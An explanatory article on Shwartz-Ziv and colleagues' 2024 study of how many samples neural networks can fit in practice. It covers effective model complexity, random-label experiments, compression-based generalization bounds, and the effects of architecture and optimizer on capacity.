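# "Just How Flexible are Neural Networks in Practice?": the 2024 study by Shwartz-Ziv, Goldblum, Bansal, Bruss, LeCun and Wilson

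## Counting parameters and measuring what a network can fit

In *Just How Flexible are Neural Networks in Practice?*, Shwartz-Ziv, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) measured how many examples a neural network can learn to reproduce without error under ordinary training, and compared that number with the network's count of parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. By a common rule of thumb, a network with a million parameters should fit about a million examples. They found that networks trained in the standard way often fit far fewer, and that the shortfall depends on the data, the design of the network and nearly every detail of the training.

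The dblp bibliography lists the paper as a 2024 preprint. It isn't among the refereed publications on the CV of Wilson, its last author, or in ML Anthology's list of Goldblum's conference papers, which runs into 2026.

A neural network is a function that applies many simple arithmetic steps to an input, such as the pixel values of a photograph, and returns an output, such as a guess at what the photograph shows. The *parameters* are the adjustable numbers in those steps. A training sample is an input paired with its *label*, the class treated as the right answer. (CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, has ten classes, including airplanes, frogs and trucks.) *Training* starts from random parameters and changes them gradually to reduce the *loss*, which measures how far the outputs are from the labels. A network *fits* a sample if it returns the right label for it after training.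 Fitting is distinct from generalization, which means returning the right labels for new photographs.

Most of the experiments use three kinds of network. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) connects every unit in one layer to every unit in the next, so its design doesn't encode which pixels are neighbors. A convolutional neural network (CNN) applies the same small filters at every position in the image, so it reuses a few parameters throughout. A vision transformer (ViT) splits the image into patches and uses attention to compute, from the patches themselves, how much each one should influence the others.

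### Where the rule of thumb comes from

Counting parameters is a good way to measure how many samples a linear regression model can fit. The model multiplies each of $d$ features of an input by a coefficient and adds up the results, so fitting $n$ samples exactly means solving $n$ linear equations in $d$ unknowns. In matrix form this is $Xw = y$, where the rows of $X$ are the inputs, $w$ holds the coefficients and $y$ holds the labels. If the rows of $X$ are linearly independent, which requires $d \geq n$, a solution exists for any labels.

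Polynomials are linear in their coefficients, so the same reasoning covers them, and Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues use them as their illustration. Take three samples with inputs 0, 1 and 2 and labels 1, 3 and 2. A parabola $a_0 + a_1x + a_2x^2$ has three coefficients, and exactly one parabola passes through the three points: $1 + 3.5x - 1.5x^2$. Change the last label from 2 to 10 and there is still a parabola that works, now $1 - 0.5x + 2.5x^2$. But add a fourth sample at $x = 3$ to the original three, and the parabola passes through it only if its label happens to be −2. A cubic has a fourth coefficient and can meet any label there. (Two samples with the same input and different labels defeat every function, so the rule excludes them.)

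A quadratic with three coefficients can fit any number of samples if their labels all lie on one parabola. When the labels are *arbitrary*, the number of coefficients determines how many samples the model can fit. This gives a clear boundary for linear models, which are overparameterized when they have more parameters than samples and underparameterized when they have fewer.

Neural networks are not linear in their parameters, so counting equations does not reveal their limits, but people applied the rule to them anyway. Practical networks often had far more parameters than training samples and fitted those samples easily, which was consistent with the rule. Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues cite several works for the assumption, including a well-known experiment by Zhang, Bengio and colleagues in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016). They replaced the label of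 every training image with a random one, so that a network could only memorize the labels. They then trained standard networks on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 without changing the optimizer's settings.

| Network | Parameters | Random labels fitted | Parameters per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (a CNN) | 1,649,402 | 100% | 33 |
| Small AlexNet (a CNN) | 1,387,786 | 99.82% | 28 |
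| MLP, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 100% | 35 |
| MLP, one hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 99.34% | 24 |

These networks did no better than chance on new images. A larger Inception network, again not tuned for the task, fitted 95.20% of the random labels on ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with $2n + d$ parameters can represent any labeling of $n$ samples with $d$ features.

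They designed the experiment to challenge the theory of generalization. The same networks did well on new images when trained on the real labels, so an inability to memorize could not explain why they generalized. The experiment is much weaker evidence for the rule of thumb than its fame suggests, because every network had at least 24 parameters per image, as the table's last column shows. The table would look the same if the true limit were one sample for every ten parameters. Finding the limit requires adding samples until the network can no longer fit them all.

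### Effective model complexity

Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent*, gave that limit a name and a definition. Let $T$ be a training procedure, meaning anything that takes a set $S$ of $n$ labeled samples and returns a classifier. The architecture, the optimizer and the length of training are all part of $T$. Its *effective model complexity* (EMC), for samples from a distribution $D$, is

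$$\mathrm{EMC}_{D,\varepsilon}(T) = \max\{\, n : \mathbb{E}_{S \sim D^n}[\mathrm{Error}_S(T(S))] \leq \varepsilon \,\}$$

EMC is the largest number of training samples at which the procedure gets at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of them wrong, averaged over random training sets of that size. Nakkiran and colleagues set $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and acknowledged that this choice was a heuristic.

Nakkiran and colleagues wanted to use EMC to locate a peak in a model's error on new data. Classical statistics predicts that this error first falls as a model grows, then rises because the larger model starts to fit noise. For many neural networks, the error then falls again with further growth, a pattern called double descent. They found the peak between the two descents about where EMC equals the number of training samples. Their informal explanation is that a network of that size can only just fit its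 data, in effectively one way, and making that solution fit a few noisy labels ruins its predictions on other inputs. A larger network can fit the same data in many ways, and training can find one that fits the noise and still works on new inputs. Longer training also raises EMC, so a single large network can pass through the peak during one long run.

In that work EMC served to say where a network stood relative to its data. Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues made it the quantity to be explained, and measured it with a search:

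1. Train the network from random parameters on a small number of samples.
2. If it reaches 100% training accuracy, discard the trained parameters, start again from new random ones, and train on a larger set of samples, freshly drawn from the full dataset.
3. If it falls short of 100%, repeat the training three more times with different random seeds, in case the failure was a fluke.
4. Stop at the first size where the failure persists. The EMC is the largest size that the network fitted perfectly.

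Reinitializing the network and drawing new images at each sample size keeps one lucky initialization or one easy set of images from affecting the rest of the search.

Here is an invented run. A network has 10,000 parameters, and the search goes up in steps of 1,000 samples. The network fits 1,000, then 2,000, then 3,000. At 4,000 the first attempt leaves six samples wrong, but one of the repeats gets them all, so the search goes on. At 5,000 all four attempts fail, with between 40 and 70 samples wrong each time. The EMC is 4,000, which makes a parameter efficiency of 0.4 samples per parameter. The real edge lies somewhere between 4,000 and 5,000, and only smaller steps would narrow it down. (The paper's description of the search does not fix a step size.)

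Requiring perfect accuracy can look fragile, since a few odd images could end the search early. Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues therefore repeated their analyses with a 98% requirement and report that this did not significantly affect the results. In the invented run, the looser rule would let 5,000 samples pass because it allows 100 errors. Single EMC values can thus change, so the reported result is best taken as applying to comparisons between networks. EMC values from the 2019 and 2024 papers are also not interchangeable, because the 2019 definition averages over runs and allows 10% error, while the 2024 definition allows no errors but permits several attempts.

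### Checking that training has finished

A network can look inflexible if its training stops too soon. Some architectures and optimizers train more slowly than others, so comparing them under a fixed training budget would make differences in speed look like differences in capacity. Nakkiran and colleagues had counted training time as part of the procedure. Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues wanted to exclude its effect, so they required every run to reach a minimum of the loss, a point from which no small change of the parameters lowers it further. They imposed three conditions.

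The first check is on the gradient, the list of slopes of the loss with respect to each parameter. At a minimum of the loss, all the slopes are zero, so the size of the gradient over all samples had to fall below a threshold. Because typical gradient sizes varied widely between networks, the researchers set the threshold by hand for each type of network, after looking at runs on a few samples where the network clearly fitted everything and converged.

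Second, the average loss had to go 10 consecutive epochs (passes through the training set) without decreasing.

A flat spot can still be a saddle point, like the middle of a mountain pass, where the ground is level but falls away on two sides. The function $x^2 - y^2$ has one at the origin, where both slopes are zero but any step along $y$ leads down. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, can be used to detect this, because a negative eigenvalue means that the loss curves downward in some direction. The third condition was that no eigenvalue lie below −0.01. Strictly, a minimum has no negative eigenvalues, but the authors chose this small tolerance after examining the eigenvalues of networks that had fitted their data perfectly.

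These checks make it much less likely that a low EMC is just the result of stopping training too early, but the network might still be able to fit more samples. A neural network's loss can have many minima, and a run that settles in a poor one passes all three checks. Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues tuned the learning rate and batch size for each setup, trying batches of 32 to 256 samples and, for their default optimizer, initial learning rates between 0.001 and 0.01. A different training recipe might have reached a minimum that fits more samples. EMC is therefore a lower bound on how many samples the network itself can fit, since training did find parameters that fit that many.

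### How EMC differs from older measures

Learning theory already had several measures of how flexible a model is, and most of them ignore training. The *VC dimension*, after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, applies to a class of functions with yes-or-no outputs. It is the size $n$ of the largest set of inputs for which the class contains a function producing each of the $2^n$ possible labelings. The definition does not consider whether an optimizer would find those functions. A class with few parameters can also have a high VC dimension. In *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) recall the example of the curves $\sin(\alpha x)$, which have a single parameter, $\alpha$, and infinite VC dimension. For any $n$, there is a set of $n$ inputs on which the curve can produce every pattern of signs, given the right choice of $\alpha$ for each pattern.

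*Rademacher complexity* comes closer to the random-label experiment. For a class $H$ of functions and a fixed set of inputs $x_1, \ldots, x_n$ it is

$$\hat{\mathfrak{R}}_n(H) = \mathbb{E}_{\sigma}\left[\sup_{h \in H} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \sigma_i h(x_i)\right]$$

where each $\sigma_i$ is +1 or −1 by the toss of a fair coin. For every pattern of tosses one takes the function in $H$ that agrees with it best, and then averages that agreement over all patterns. If the functions take values between −1 and 1, a result near 1 means that the class can match almost any random labels on these inputs. Zhang and colleagues expected about that value for the networks they had tested. The measure does depend on the inputs, unlike VC dimension. But it too ranges over every function in the class, within reach of training or not, and its labels are always random. EMC can use the real labels as well,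 and the choice matters a good deal, since networks turn out to fit fewer samples when the labels are random.

*Expressiveness* is the loosest of these terms, and covers all the functions that an architecture can represent under any setting of its parameters. The survey *Model Complexity of Deep Learning* (2021) distinguishes this from the effective complexity of a model with particular parameter values, and describes research in which effective complexity was far lower than expressiveness. Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues use "capacity" and "flexibility" when they discuss EMC, rather than "expressiveness" or "complexity", even though the C stands for "complexity".

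### Data, training settings and compute

Finding a network's EMC requires more data than the network can fit, and common image datasets can be too small. A CNN with a few million parameters may well fit all of CIFAR-10, in which case the search finds no limit. Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues therefore used a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to create ImageNet-20MS, a dataset of 20 million synthetic images of 128 × 128 pixels in ten classes. Most of the main results come from this dataset. They also used MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet and three tabular datasets on forest cover, income and credit.

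Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues varied the size of their networks mainly by changing the width, the number of units or filters in each layer. Their default optimizer was stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each update from a small random batch of samples, and they compared it with four others. To avoid confounding effects, they did not use data augmentation (training on cropped or otherwise altered copies of the images). Augmentation would also have made it unclear what counts as one sample. By default they also left out weight decay, a penalty on large parameters that could itself limit what a network fits.

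The experiments took about 3,000 hours on NVIDIA V100 GPUs. That is not much, since a single EMC value requires a series of training runs and many of the reported values average over five trials. Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues acknowledge that limited computation restricted the number and scale of their experiments. They call the study a "broad but shallow exploration", with many factors and only a few settings of each, and caution that other criteria for a perfect fit might give slightly different EMC values.

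## Real labels, random labels and generalization

Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues first measured EMC on four image datasets and several tabular ones, using two-layer MLPs of varying width and CNNs of varying depth and width. The networks fitted the most samples on the tabular data. Among the image datasets, EMC rose with test accuracy, the share of new images that a trained network classifies correctly. EMC was highest on MNIST, where test accuracy is above 99%, and lowest on ImageNet.

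A simple mechanism could link the two. Suppose a network trained on 10,000 images classifies 95% of new images correctly. If another 10,000 images are added to the training set, the network already classifies about 9,500 of them correctly, so training only has to fit the other 500. If the labels are random and there are ten classes, the network will match about 1,000 of the new labels by chance and have to memorize the other 9,000.

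Four image datasets are a small sample, though, and they differ in more than difficulty, including image size and number of classes. Networks could still fit more samples from the tabular datasets than from the image datasets when the researchers reduced every dataset to two classes. To find out which factors matter, the researchers had to change one at a time.

### Changing the labels and the images

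Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues made three altered versions of ImageNet-20MS. In the first, they assigned each image a random class. In the second, they replaced the images with Gaussian noise. In the third, they rearranged the pixels of every image by the same permutation. They measured the EMC of MLPs and two-layer CNNs of varying width on the original and each altered version, with five trials per measurement.

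| Training data | Samples fitted by MLPs | Samples fitted by CNNs |
|---|---|---|
| Real images, real labels | Fewer than parameters | More than parameters |
| Real images, random labels | Far fewer than with real labels | Far fewer than with real labels |
| Gaussian noise | More than with real images and labels | Far fewer than with real images and labels |
| Shuffled pixels, real labels | Same as unshuffled | Fewer than unshuffled |

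With random labels, both kinds of network fitted fewer samples than they had parameters, but the number of samples grew roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. Neural networks that have to memorize labels therefore have a limit similar to the one for linear models.

Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues report in their abstract that networks fit significantly fewer samples than they have parameters. This is true of MLPs with real or random labels and of CNNs with random labels, but not of CNNs with real labels. A model can fit more samples than it has parameters when the labels follow a pattern that suits it, just as a quadratic with three parameters can fit any number of points that lie on a parabola. The dataset may also help the CNNs, because synthetic images could be more regular than photographs.

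Shuffling the pixels could not have affected the MLPs, so their result is a useful check on the measurement. The first layer of an MLP has a separate weight for every pixel, and those weights start as independent random numbers, so moving the pixels only changes which weight belongs to which pixel. A CNN's filters, by contrast, cover small squares of neighboring pixels, and after the shuffle the pixels in a square are mostly unrelated.

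Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues report that noise images raised the EMC of both MLPs and CNNs. For CNNs, they must be comparing noise with real images under random labels, since CNNs fitted far more correctly labeled images than noise images. They tentatively suggest that noise images are easy to separate because they lie far apart in a high-dimensional space. A calculation supports this explanation. An image of 128 × 128 pixels with three color values per pixel is a point in 49,152 dimensions. If each value is drawn independently from a standard normal distribution, two such images lie about $\sqrt{2 \times 49{,}152} \approx 314$ apart, with a standard deviation of only about 1. So no two noise images are nearly identical but labeled differently, as two photographs with random labels can be. This spacing helped the MLPs more than the real connection between images and classes did, so they can't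 have been exploiting that connection very well.

### Does the rise in EMC predict generalization?

The most ambitious claim in the paper rests on the difference between the two kinds of label. For a range of CNNs and MLPs, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues computed the percentage by which EMC rises when real labels replace random ones:

$$\text{rise} = 100\% \times \frac{\mathrm{EMC}_{\text{real}} - \mathrm{EMC}_{\text{random}}}{\mathrm{EMC}_{\text{random}}}$$

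A network that fits 4,000 randomly labeled images and 10,000 correctly labeled ones has a rise of 150%. Shwartz-Ziv et al. compared the rise with the generalization gap, the difference between a network's performance on its training data and on new data. Networks with a larger rise tended to have a smaller gap, meaning that they generalized better. The Pearson correlation was −0.928 for CNNs and −0.869 for MLPs, where −1 would mean that the points lie exactly on a falling line.

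These correlations are strong, but they are weaker evidence than they seem because network size could be affecting both quantities. Each correlation comes from different configurations of a single kind of network, and the accompanying plot, for CIFAR-100, has parameter count on its horizontal axis. For example, five hypothetical networks of increasing width might have rises of 50, 80, 105, 120 and 130% and gaps of 40, 36, 33, 31 and 30 percentage points. The correlation would be stronger than −0.99 even if width alone reduced the gap and the rise had no effect on it. Comparing networks with equal parameter counts would help to separate these explanations, but the reported correlations do not control for parameter count.

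The influence could also run from generalization to EMC. Good generalization by itself would produce a high EMC on real labels, because it leaves training with little to fix as the dataset grows. Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues similarly credit generalization with enabling CNNs to fit more samples than their parameter count suggests. On this reading, the rise in EMC is closer to a restatement of good generalization than to a cause of it. The rise is of theoretical interest but is not a practical predictor of generalization, because measuring it takes two long series of training runs, whereas testing one trained network on a few thousand held-out images measures generalization directly.

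A better test of cause is to change how much a network memorizes and measure the effect on its generalization. Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026) did this in *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* by giving every training image a second, random label. They added a small output layer that learned to predict this label from the network's internal features, while the rest of the network trained on the correct labels. In a ViT trained on ImageNet, the added layer reached about 70% accuracy on the random labels. Ordinary training had evidently left the features specific enough to distinguish most of the images.

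Becker and colleagues then added a penalty for features that could be used to predict the random labels. On ImageNet, this raised test accuracy by 1.5%, to 68.5%. With a CNN on CIFAR-100, even a weak penalty lowered test accuracy while leaving training accuracy unchanged. They hypothesize that memorization helps when a training set contains too few examples of some kinds of image. How well an extra layer can predict random labels from the features is a different quantity from EMC. Still, these results are evidence against a simple rule that a network will generalize better if it becomes worse at fitting random labels.

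### Counting bits instead of parameters

Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues interpret their correlation through PAC-Bayes theory, which starts from a *prior*, a weighting of hypotheses (functions from inputs to labels) fixed before seeing the training data. Under this theory, a very flexible model can have a useful guarantee about its performance on new data if the prior gives enough weight to the functions that fit the correct labels. The older theory of VC dimension and Rademacher complexity gives no such guarantee for a model that can fit any labels. Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues take the higher EMC on real labels as a sign of a preference for functions that fit the correct labels.

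Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, sets out a simple relative of the PAC-Bayes guarantees, the *countable-hypothesis bound*. Let $R(h)$ be the expected error of hypothesis $h$ on new data and $\hat{R}(h)$ its average error on $n$ independent training samples. Let $\Delta$ be the width of the range in which the error on one sample can lie, and $P(h)$ the prior weight of $h$. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, every hypothesis satisfies

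$$R(h) \leq \hat{R}(h) + \Delta\sqrt{\frac{\ln \frac{1}{P(h)} + \ln \frac{1}{\delta}}{2n}}$$

By Hoeffding's inequality, the true error of a single hypothesis chosen in advance exceeds its training error by $t$ or more with probability at most $e^{-2nt^2/\Delta^2}$. Setting that expression equal to $P(h)\delta$ for each hypothesis $h$ and solving for $t$ gives the square-root term. Because the prior weights add up to at most 1, the probability that at least one hypothesis exceeds its own limit is at most $\delta$. The bound therefore covers whichever hypothesis training produces.

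The number of parameters appears nowhere in the formula. The prior can instead reward short descriptions, by giving a hypothesis that takes $b$ bits to write down the weight $2^{-b}$, which makes $\ln(1/P(h))$ equal to $b \ln 2$. Take $n = 50{,}000$, as for CIFAR-10, with $\Delta = 1$ and $\delta = 0.05$. For a hypothesis of 10,000 bits the square-root term is

$$\sqrt{\frac{6{,}931 + 3}{100{,}000}} \approx 0.26$$

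If this hypothesis makes no training errors, one can be 95% confident that it gets at most 26% of new images wrong. Compare a hypothesis that encodes 50,000 random labels. Each label in ten classes takes $\log_2 10 \approx 3.32$ bits, so the total is about 166,000 bits and the term becomes

$$\sqrt{\frac{115{,}129 + 3}{100{,}000}} \approx 1.07$$

An error rate can't exceed 1, so this bound guarantees nothing. No valid bound could guarantee an error rate below 90% here, because every function gets 90% of random ten-class labels wrong on new images.

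The bound is useful for a real network only if the trained function can be heavily compressed. The smallest network in Zhang and colleagues' random-label experiment has about 1.2 million parameters. Storing them at 32 bits each takes 38.7 million bits, which makes the square-root term about 16. The term falls below 1 only if the trained function can be described in under about 144,000 bits, less than 0.4% of the original length. Such compression is feasible. Wilson cites a bound by Lotfi and colleagues that guarantees, with at least 95% probability, an error of no more than 16.6% on CIFAR-10 for a model with millions of parameters.

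A network that can memorize random labels can still have a generalization guarantee when it trains on real labels, provided that the function it learns from the real labels is compressible. The EMC results fit this account, but Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues go too far in writing that their correlation "confirms the theoretical underpinnings of generalization". EMC is a number of samples, and they did not measure the description lengths of the networks in the correlation or calculate a generalization bound for them.

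### Does deep learning require rethinking generalization?

Zhang and colleagues concluded from their random-label experiment that nobody had yet found a precise formal measure under which these enormous models are simple, and they kept that position in a second version of the paper five years later. Wilson replies that such a measure had existed for decades in Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given function. Nobody can compute it exactly, but the size of a compressed file that stores the trained network gives an upper limit, which is all the generalization bound requires.

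Wilson calls parameter counting "a poor proxy for model complexity" and puts *soft inductive biases* in its place. A hard bias rules functions out. A CNN has one, since it is in effect an MLP with many connections removed and others forced to share weights. A soft bias rules nothing out but favors some functions over others that fit the data equally well. His running example is a polynomial $\sum_j w_j x^j$ of high degree, trained to minimize its error on the data plus the penalty

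$$\sum_j \gamma^j w_j^2, \qquad \gamma > 1$$

The penalty grows with the power of $x$, so training uses the high powers only as far as fitting the data requires. If the points lie on a straight line, the result is nearly a straight line, however many coefficients are available. Wilson fitted three regression problems of differing complexity with polynomials of degree 2 and 15 and with a penalized polynomial of degree 15. The penalized polynomial matched or beat the others on every problem and at every training set size. A penalized polynomial of degree 150 gave reasonable fits to structured data and could also fit pure noise perfectly, the same behavior that had seemed so puzzling in neural networks.

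Sterkenburg and colleagues are not persuaded that this settles the matter, because the newer accounts use "simple" differently from classical theory. Classical theorems connect the simplicity of a whole class of functions to good generalization, whatever the data are like. The newer accounts attribute simplicity to the individual function that training selects, and Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no comparable theorem for that. They grant that compression bounds apply to individual functions, but those bounds are tight only if the functions that fit the data happen to be compressible under the chosen prior, which is an assumption about the data. They add that description length depends on the language of the description.

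Wilson's answer to the last point is that a compiler can translate any program from one language into another, so changing the language lengthens a description by at most the length of the compiler. He puts this at kilobytes, which is negligible beside terabytes of training data but not for CIFAR-10. A 10-kilobyte compiler takes 80,000 bits, which alone would contribute 0.74 to the bound in the calculation above. The guarantee holds for any language chosen in advance, but with 50,000 samples, whether the bound is useful can depend on that choice.

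Wilson seems right that existing theory can distinguish a network trained on real labels from one trained on random labels, which was the test Zhang and colleagues had set. Sterkenburg and colleagues seem right that the bound leaves the more interesting question open. It certifies a compressible solution once training has found one, but it doesn't explain why gradient descent finds such solutions or why they exist for photographs of frogs and trucks. Wilson accepts part of this and says it is an open question why larger networks appear to have a stronger bias toward compressible functions.

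Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that the random-label experiment rules out one defense of the classical account, which supposes that training reaches only a small and simple part of the functions a network can represent. In that experiment, training also reached functions that memorize noise. Their argument applies only to training sets small enough for the network to memorize. When the training set size is between a network's EMC on random labels and its EMC on real ones, the network fits real labels perfectly but not random ones, so the defense could still hold there. It is unclear how much this helps the classical account, because a network that falls short of 100% on random labels may still fit nearly all of them.

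### Other measures of complexity

Several measures of complexity need only a single trained network, where EMC needs many training runs. The one that Wilson relies on for intuition is *effective dimensionality*, an idea from the early 1990s that Maddox, Benton and Wilson (2020), in *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models*, revived. It uses the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of the Hessian, the curvatures of the loss at the trained parameters:

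$$N_{\text{eff}} = \sum_i \frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i + z}$$

Here $z$ is a positive constant. A direction with strong curvature, where the data constrain the parameters tightly, adds nearly 1 to the total, and a flat direction adds nearly 0. With $z = 1$, eigenvalues of 100, 10 and 0.01 give a total of about 1.9. In one experiment, Maddox and colleagues trained a network with 2,181 parameters to classify points in a plane, then moved its parameters a long way along the 500 flattest directions. The network still classified every point as before. In CNNs trained to near-zero loss on CIFAR-100, effective dimensionality tracked test loss much more closely than parameter count did, and it fell as the networks grew wider. However, rescaling a network's parameters can change its effective dimensionality without changing the function it computes, so the measure allows comparisons only between networks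 parameterized in the same way.

The measures proposed in 2025 and 2026 also don't count samples, and mostly offer either less computation or a firmer theoretical basis. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, consider the theoretical case for the Hessian weak and use the local learning coefficient, which describes how fast the volume of nearly-as-good parameter settings shrinks as the tolerance tightens. In language models of up to 6.9 billion parameters, a higher coefficient went with lower compressibility. Zhou and Landsittel (2026), in *Measuring Neural Network Complexity via Effective Degrees of Freedom*, flip a few training labels, retrain, and record how much the network's outputs shift toward the new labels. This resembles the random-label test, but it requires repeated training, and they tried it on networks with at most ten hidden units. Allerbo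 and Schön (2026), in *A Rigorous, Tractable Measure of Model Complexity*, call EMC intuitive but often impossible to calculate in practice, especially for overparameterized models. They compare the gradients of a network's output at pairs of inputs. If the gradients are parallel, any change to the parameters moves both outputs together and the model is rigid, while perpendicular gradients let it adjust each output separately. When they plotted test error against this measure instead of network size, double descent disappeared for neural networks, because beyond a certain size the larger networks measured as less complex.

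## How architecture and training method change what a network can fit

CNNs fitted more correctly labeled images than ViTs or MLPs with the same number of parameters, and Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues found this lead at every network size. When they gave the images random labels, the order stayed the same. They infer that CNNs owe their lead partly to their design, and not only to better generalization. The argument runs like this:

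1. A network that generalizes better has less left to memorize, so generalization could explain the lead on real labels.
2. Random labels allow no generalization, because the label of one image carries no information about the label of another.
3. CNNs lead on random labels too.
4. So something in the architecture, apart from generalization, contributes to the lead.

The random-label result shows that generalization isn't the whole explanation, but not that CNNs are better at storing arbitrary data, because only the labels were random. The images still contained edges, textures and objects, which suit a CNN's filters. A CNN may need fewer parameters than an MLP to tell two natural images apart, whatever their labels.

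Image content seems to affect how many images a network can fit even when the labels are random. Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues randomly merged the classes of CIFAR-100 into fewer classes and found that CNNs could then fit fewer randomly labeled images. If only storage mattered, the CNNs should have fit more, because a random label holds about 6.6 bits with 100 classes and only 1 bit with two. They attribute the result to the network having to put more dissimilar images into the same class, which goes against its bias. If they are right, EMC on random labels partly reflects which images a network treats as similar.

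Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues write that the order holds on "random data", but their plot comparing all three architectures uses only real images, with real or random labels. Noise images with random labels would be a cleaner test.

### What weight sharing saves

The CNNs' advantage is less surprising given how few parameters a convolutional layer needs. Suppose the input is a color image of 32 × 32 pixels, which has 3,072 values, and the layer has 16 filters of 3 × 3 pixels. Each filter has 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 weights and one bias (a constant added to its output), so the layer has 16 × 28 = 448 parameters. With padding at the edges, it produces 32 × 32 × 16 = 16,384 outputs. In a fully connected layer with as many outputs, each output needs its own 3,072 weights and a bias, which is already more parameters than the whole convolutional layer has, and the total is 50,348,032.

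Larger images widen the difference. At 128 × 128 pixels the convolutional layer still has 448 parameters, but one fully connected unit has 49,153. An MLP with a million parameters could then have at most 20 units in its first layer, so everything it computes about an image would depend on 20 numbers. A CNN of the same size can afford many filters in many layers. It also does much more arithmetic per parameter, since it uses each weight at every position. Equal parameter counts are therefore far from equal amounts of computation. (ViTs share weights too, across patches, so sharing by itself doesn't explain why CNNs beat them.)

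Weight sharing is a hard constraint, and Wilson argues that hard constraints are unnecessary and arguably undesirable. As a softer version of a CNN, he describes an MLP trained with penalties on the weights a CNN would lack and on differences between the weights a CNN would share. If convolution suits the data, training produces a network close to a CNN, and otherwise the network can depart from one. Wilson cites work in which such soft preferences for a symmetry often did as well as building it in exactly, and did much better when the data had the symmetry only approximately or not at all.

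These positions are compatible because they concern different goals. Wilson's softened CNN might classify new images as well as a real CNN, but its first layer in the example above would have 50 million parameters instead of 448, so its parameter efficiency would be very low. Wilson also reports that trained ViTs can be more translation equivariant than CNNs, meaning that when an image is shifted, their internal features shift more exactly by the same amount. CNNs are designed to have this property, but in practice it is disrupted by aliasing, a distortion that comes from sampling an image too coarsely. ViTs can learn the property from data, which EMC per parameter does not measure.

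### Depth, width and activation functions

Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues also compared ways of adding parameters to ResNets, a family of deep CNNs. They added filters, added layers, or used one of two published scaling methods. The EfficientNet method increases depth, width and image resolution together in fixed proportions, while ResNet-RS adapts the scaling to the model's size, the length of training and the size of the dataset. ResNet-RS gave the highest EMC for a given number of parameters, and adding layers was more efficient than adding filters. Both results also held on random labels. For ViTs, too, scaling one dimension at a time could be worse than scaling them together.

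Part of the reason may be that widening a layer adds many weights. A convolutional layer that takes 64 channels to 64 channels with 3 × 3 filters has 36,864 weights. Doubling the channels on both sides raises that to 147,456, as many as four layers of the original width. The comparison with EfficientNet is complicated because resolution itself affects EMC. When Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues resized images to between 16 × 16 and 256 × 256 pixels, CNNs fitted more of the small ones with real labels. EfficientNet's scaling enlarges the images as the network grows, so it may also make the task harder.

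The study scaled networks by width by default, which is less efficient than scaling depth. With deeper networks, its main comparisons might have shown a somewhat higher EMC relative to parameter count.

An *activation function* is the nonlinear step that a network applies between layers. The usual choice today is ReLU, $\max(0, z)$, which came into use because gradients tend to vanish or explode in deep networks with older functions such as tanh. CNNs with ReLU fitted more samples than CNNs with tanh or with the identity function, which leaves its input unchanged. The identity function serves as a baseline because, without a nonlinearity, a stack of layers is equivalent to a single linear map, so extra layers add parameters but no new functions.

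Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues suggest that ReLU probably helps "by improving generalization", but their own results make this doubtful. They plot the activation functions in one panel for real labels and another for random labels, and describe ReLU networks as more flexible in a single caption for both. If ReLU's advantage holds on random labels, generalization can't be the whole reason for it, by the same argument they apply to CNNs.

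They add that training reached minima with every activation function, so ReLU's advantage is not only that it makes minima easier to find. The checks for minima are weakest for tanh, though. When the input to a tanh unit is large, its output barely changes, so both the gradient and the curvature of the loss can be close to zero far from any minimum, and a run stuck there could pass every check.

### Stochastic and full-batch training

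Full-batch gradient descent computes each update from the entire training set, while SGD uses small batches, which give a noisy estimate of the same gradient. Many researchers believe that SGD generalizes well because this noise acts as a regularizer, steering training toward *flat minima*, where small changes to the parameters barely raise the loss. Classical regularizers restrict what a model can fit, so if SGD's noise worked the same way, SGD should fit fewer samples than full-batch descent.

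Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues trained CNNs on CIFAR-100 with SGD, full-batch gradient descent, Adam, AdamW and Shampoo. Adam scales each parameter's step using that parameter's past gradients, and AdamW differs only in how it applies weight decay. Shampoo multiplies the gradient by matrices built from past gradients, so each parameter's step also depends on the gradients of other parameters. SGD and Shampoo fitted the most samples when the labels were real, but this advantage disappeared when the labels were random.

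The result is a good argument against equating regularization with reduced capacity. It fits rather well with the belief that SGD favors solutions that generalize, since a network that generalizes better has less to memorize, which would help it fit real labels but not random ones. Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues also suggest that the extra capacity may be related to better generalization. Noise from small batches can't by itself explain the optimizers' ranking, because Adam also trains on small batches.

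A more mundane possibility is that full-batch descent made too few updates. It makes only one update per epoch. With 12,800 samples and batches of 128, SGD makes 100, so the requirement of ten epochs without progress means 1,000 updates for SGD and ten for full-batch descent.

Tuning could matter as well. The appendix to the EMC study gives learning rates for SGD, Adam and AdamW, but no separate range for full-batch descent. Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021), in *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization*, had already shown how much full-batch training depends on its settings. They trained a ResNet with 18 layers on CIFAR-10, with data augmentation, and changed the full-batch recipe step by step:

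| Training method | Updates | Accuracy on held-out images |
|---|---|---|
| SGD, batches of 128 | 117,000 | 95.70% |
| Full batch, same settings | 300 | 75.42% |
| Longer training, gentler learning-rate schedule | 3,000 | 87.36% |
| Gradient clipping added | 3,000 | 93.85% |
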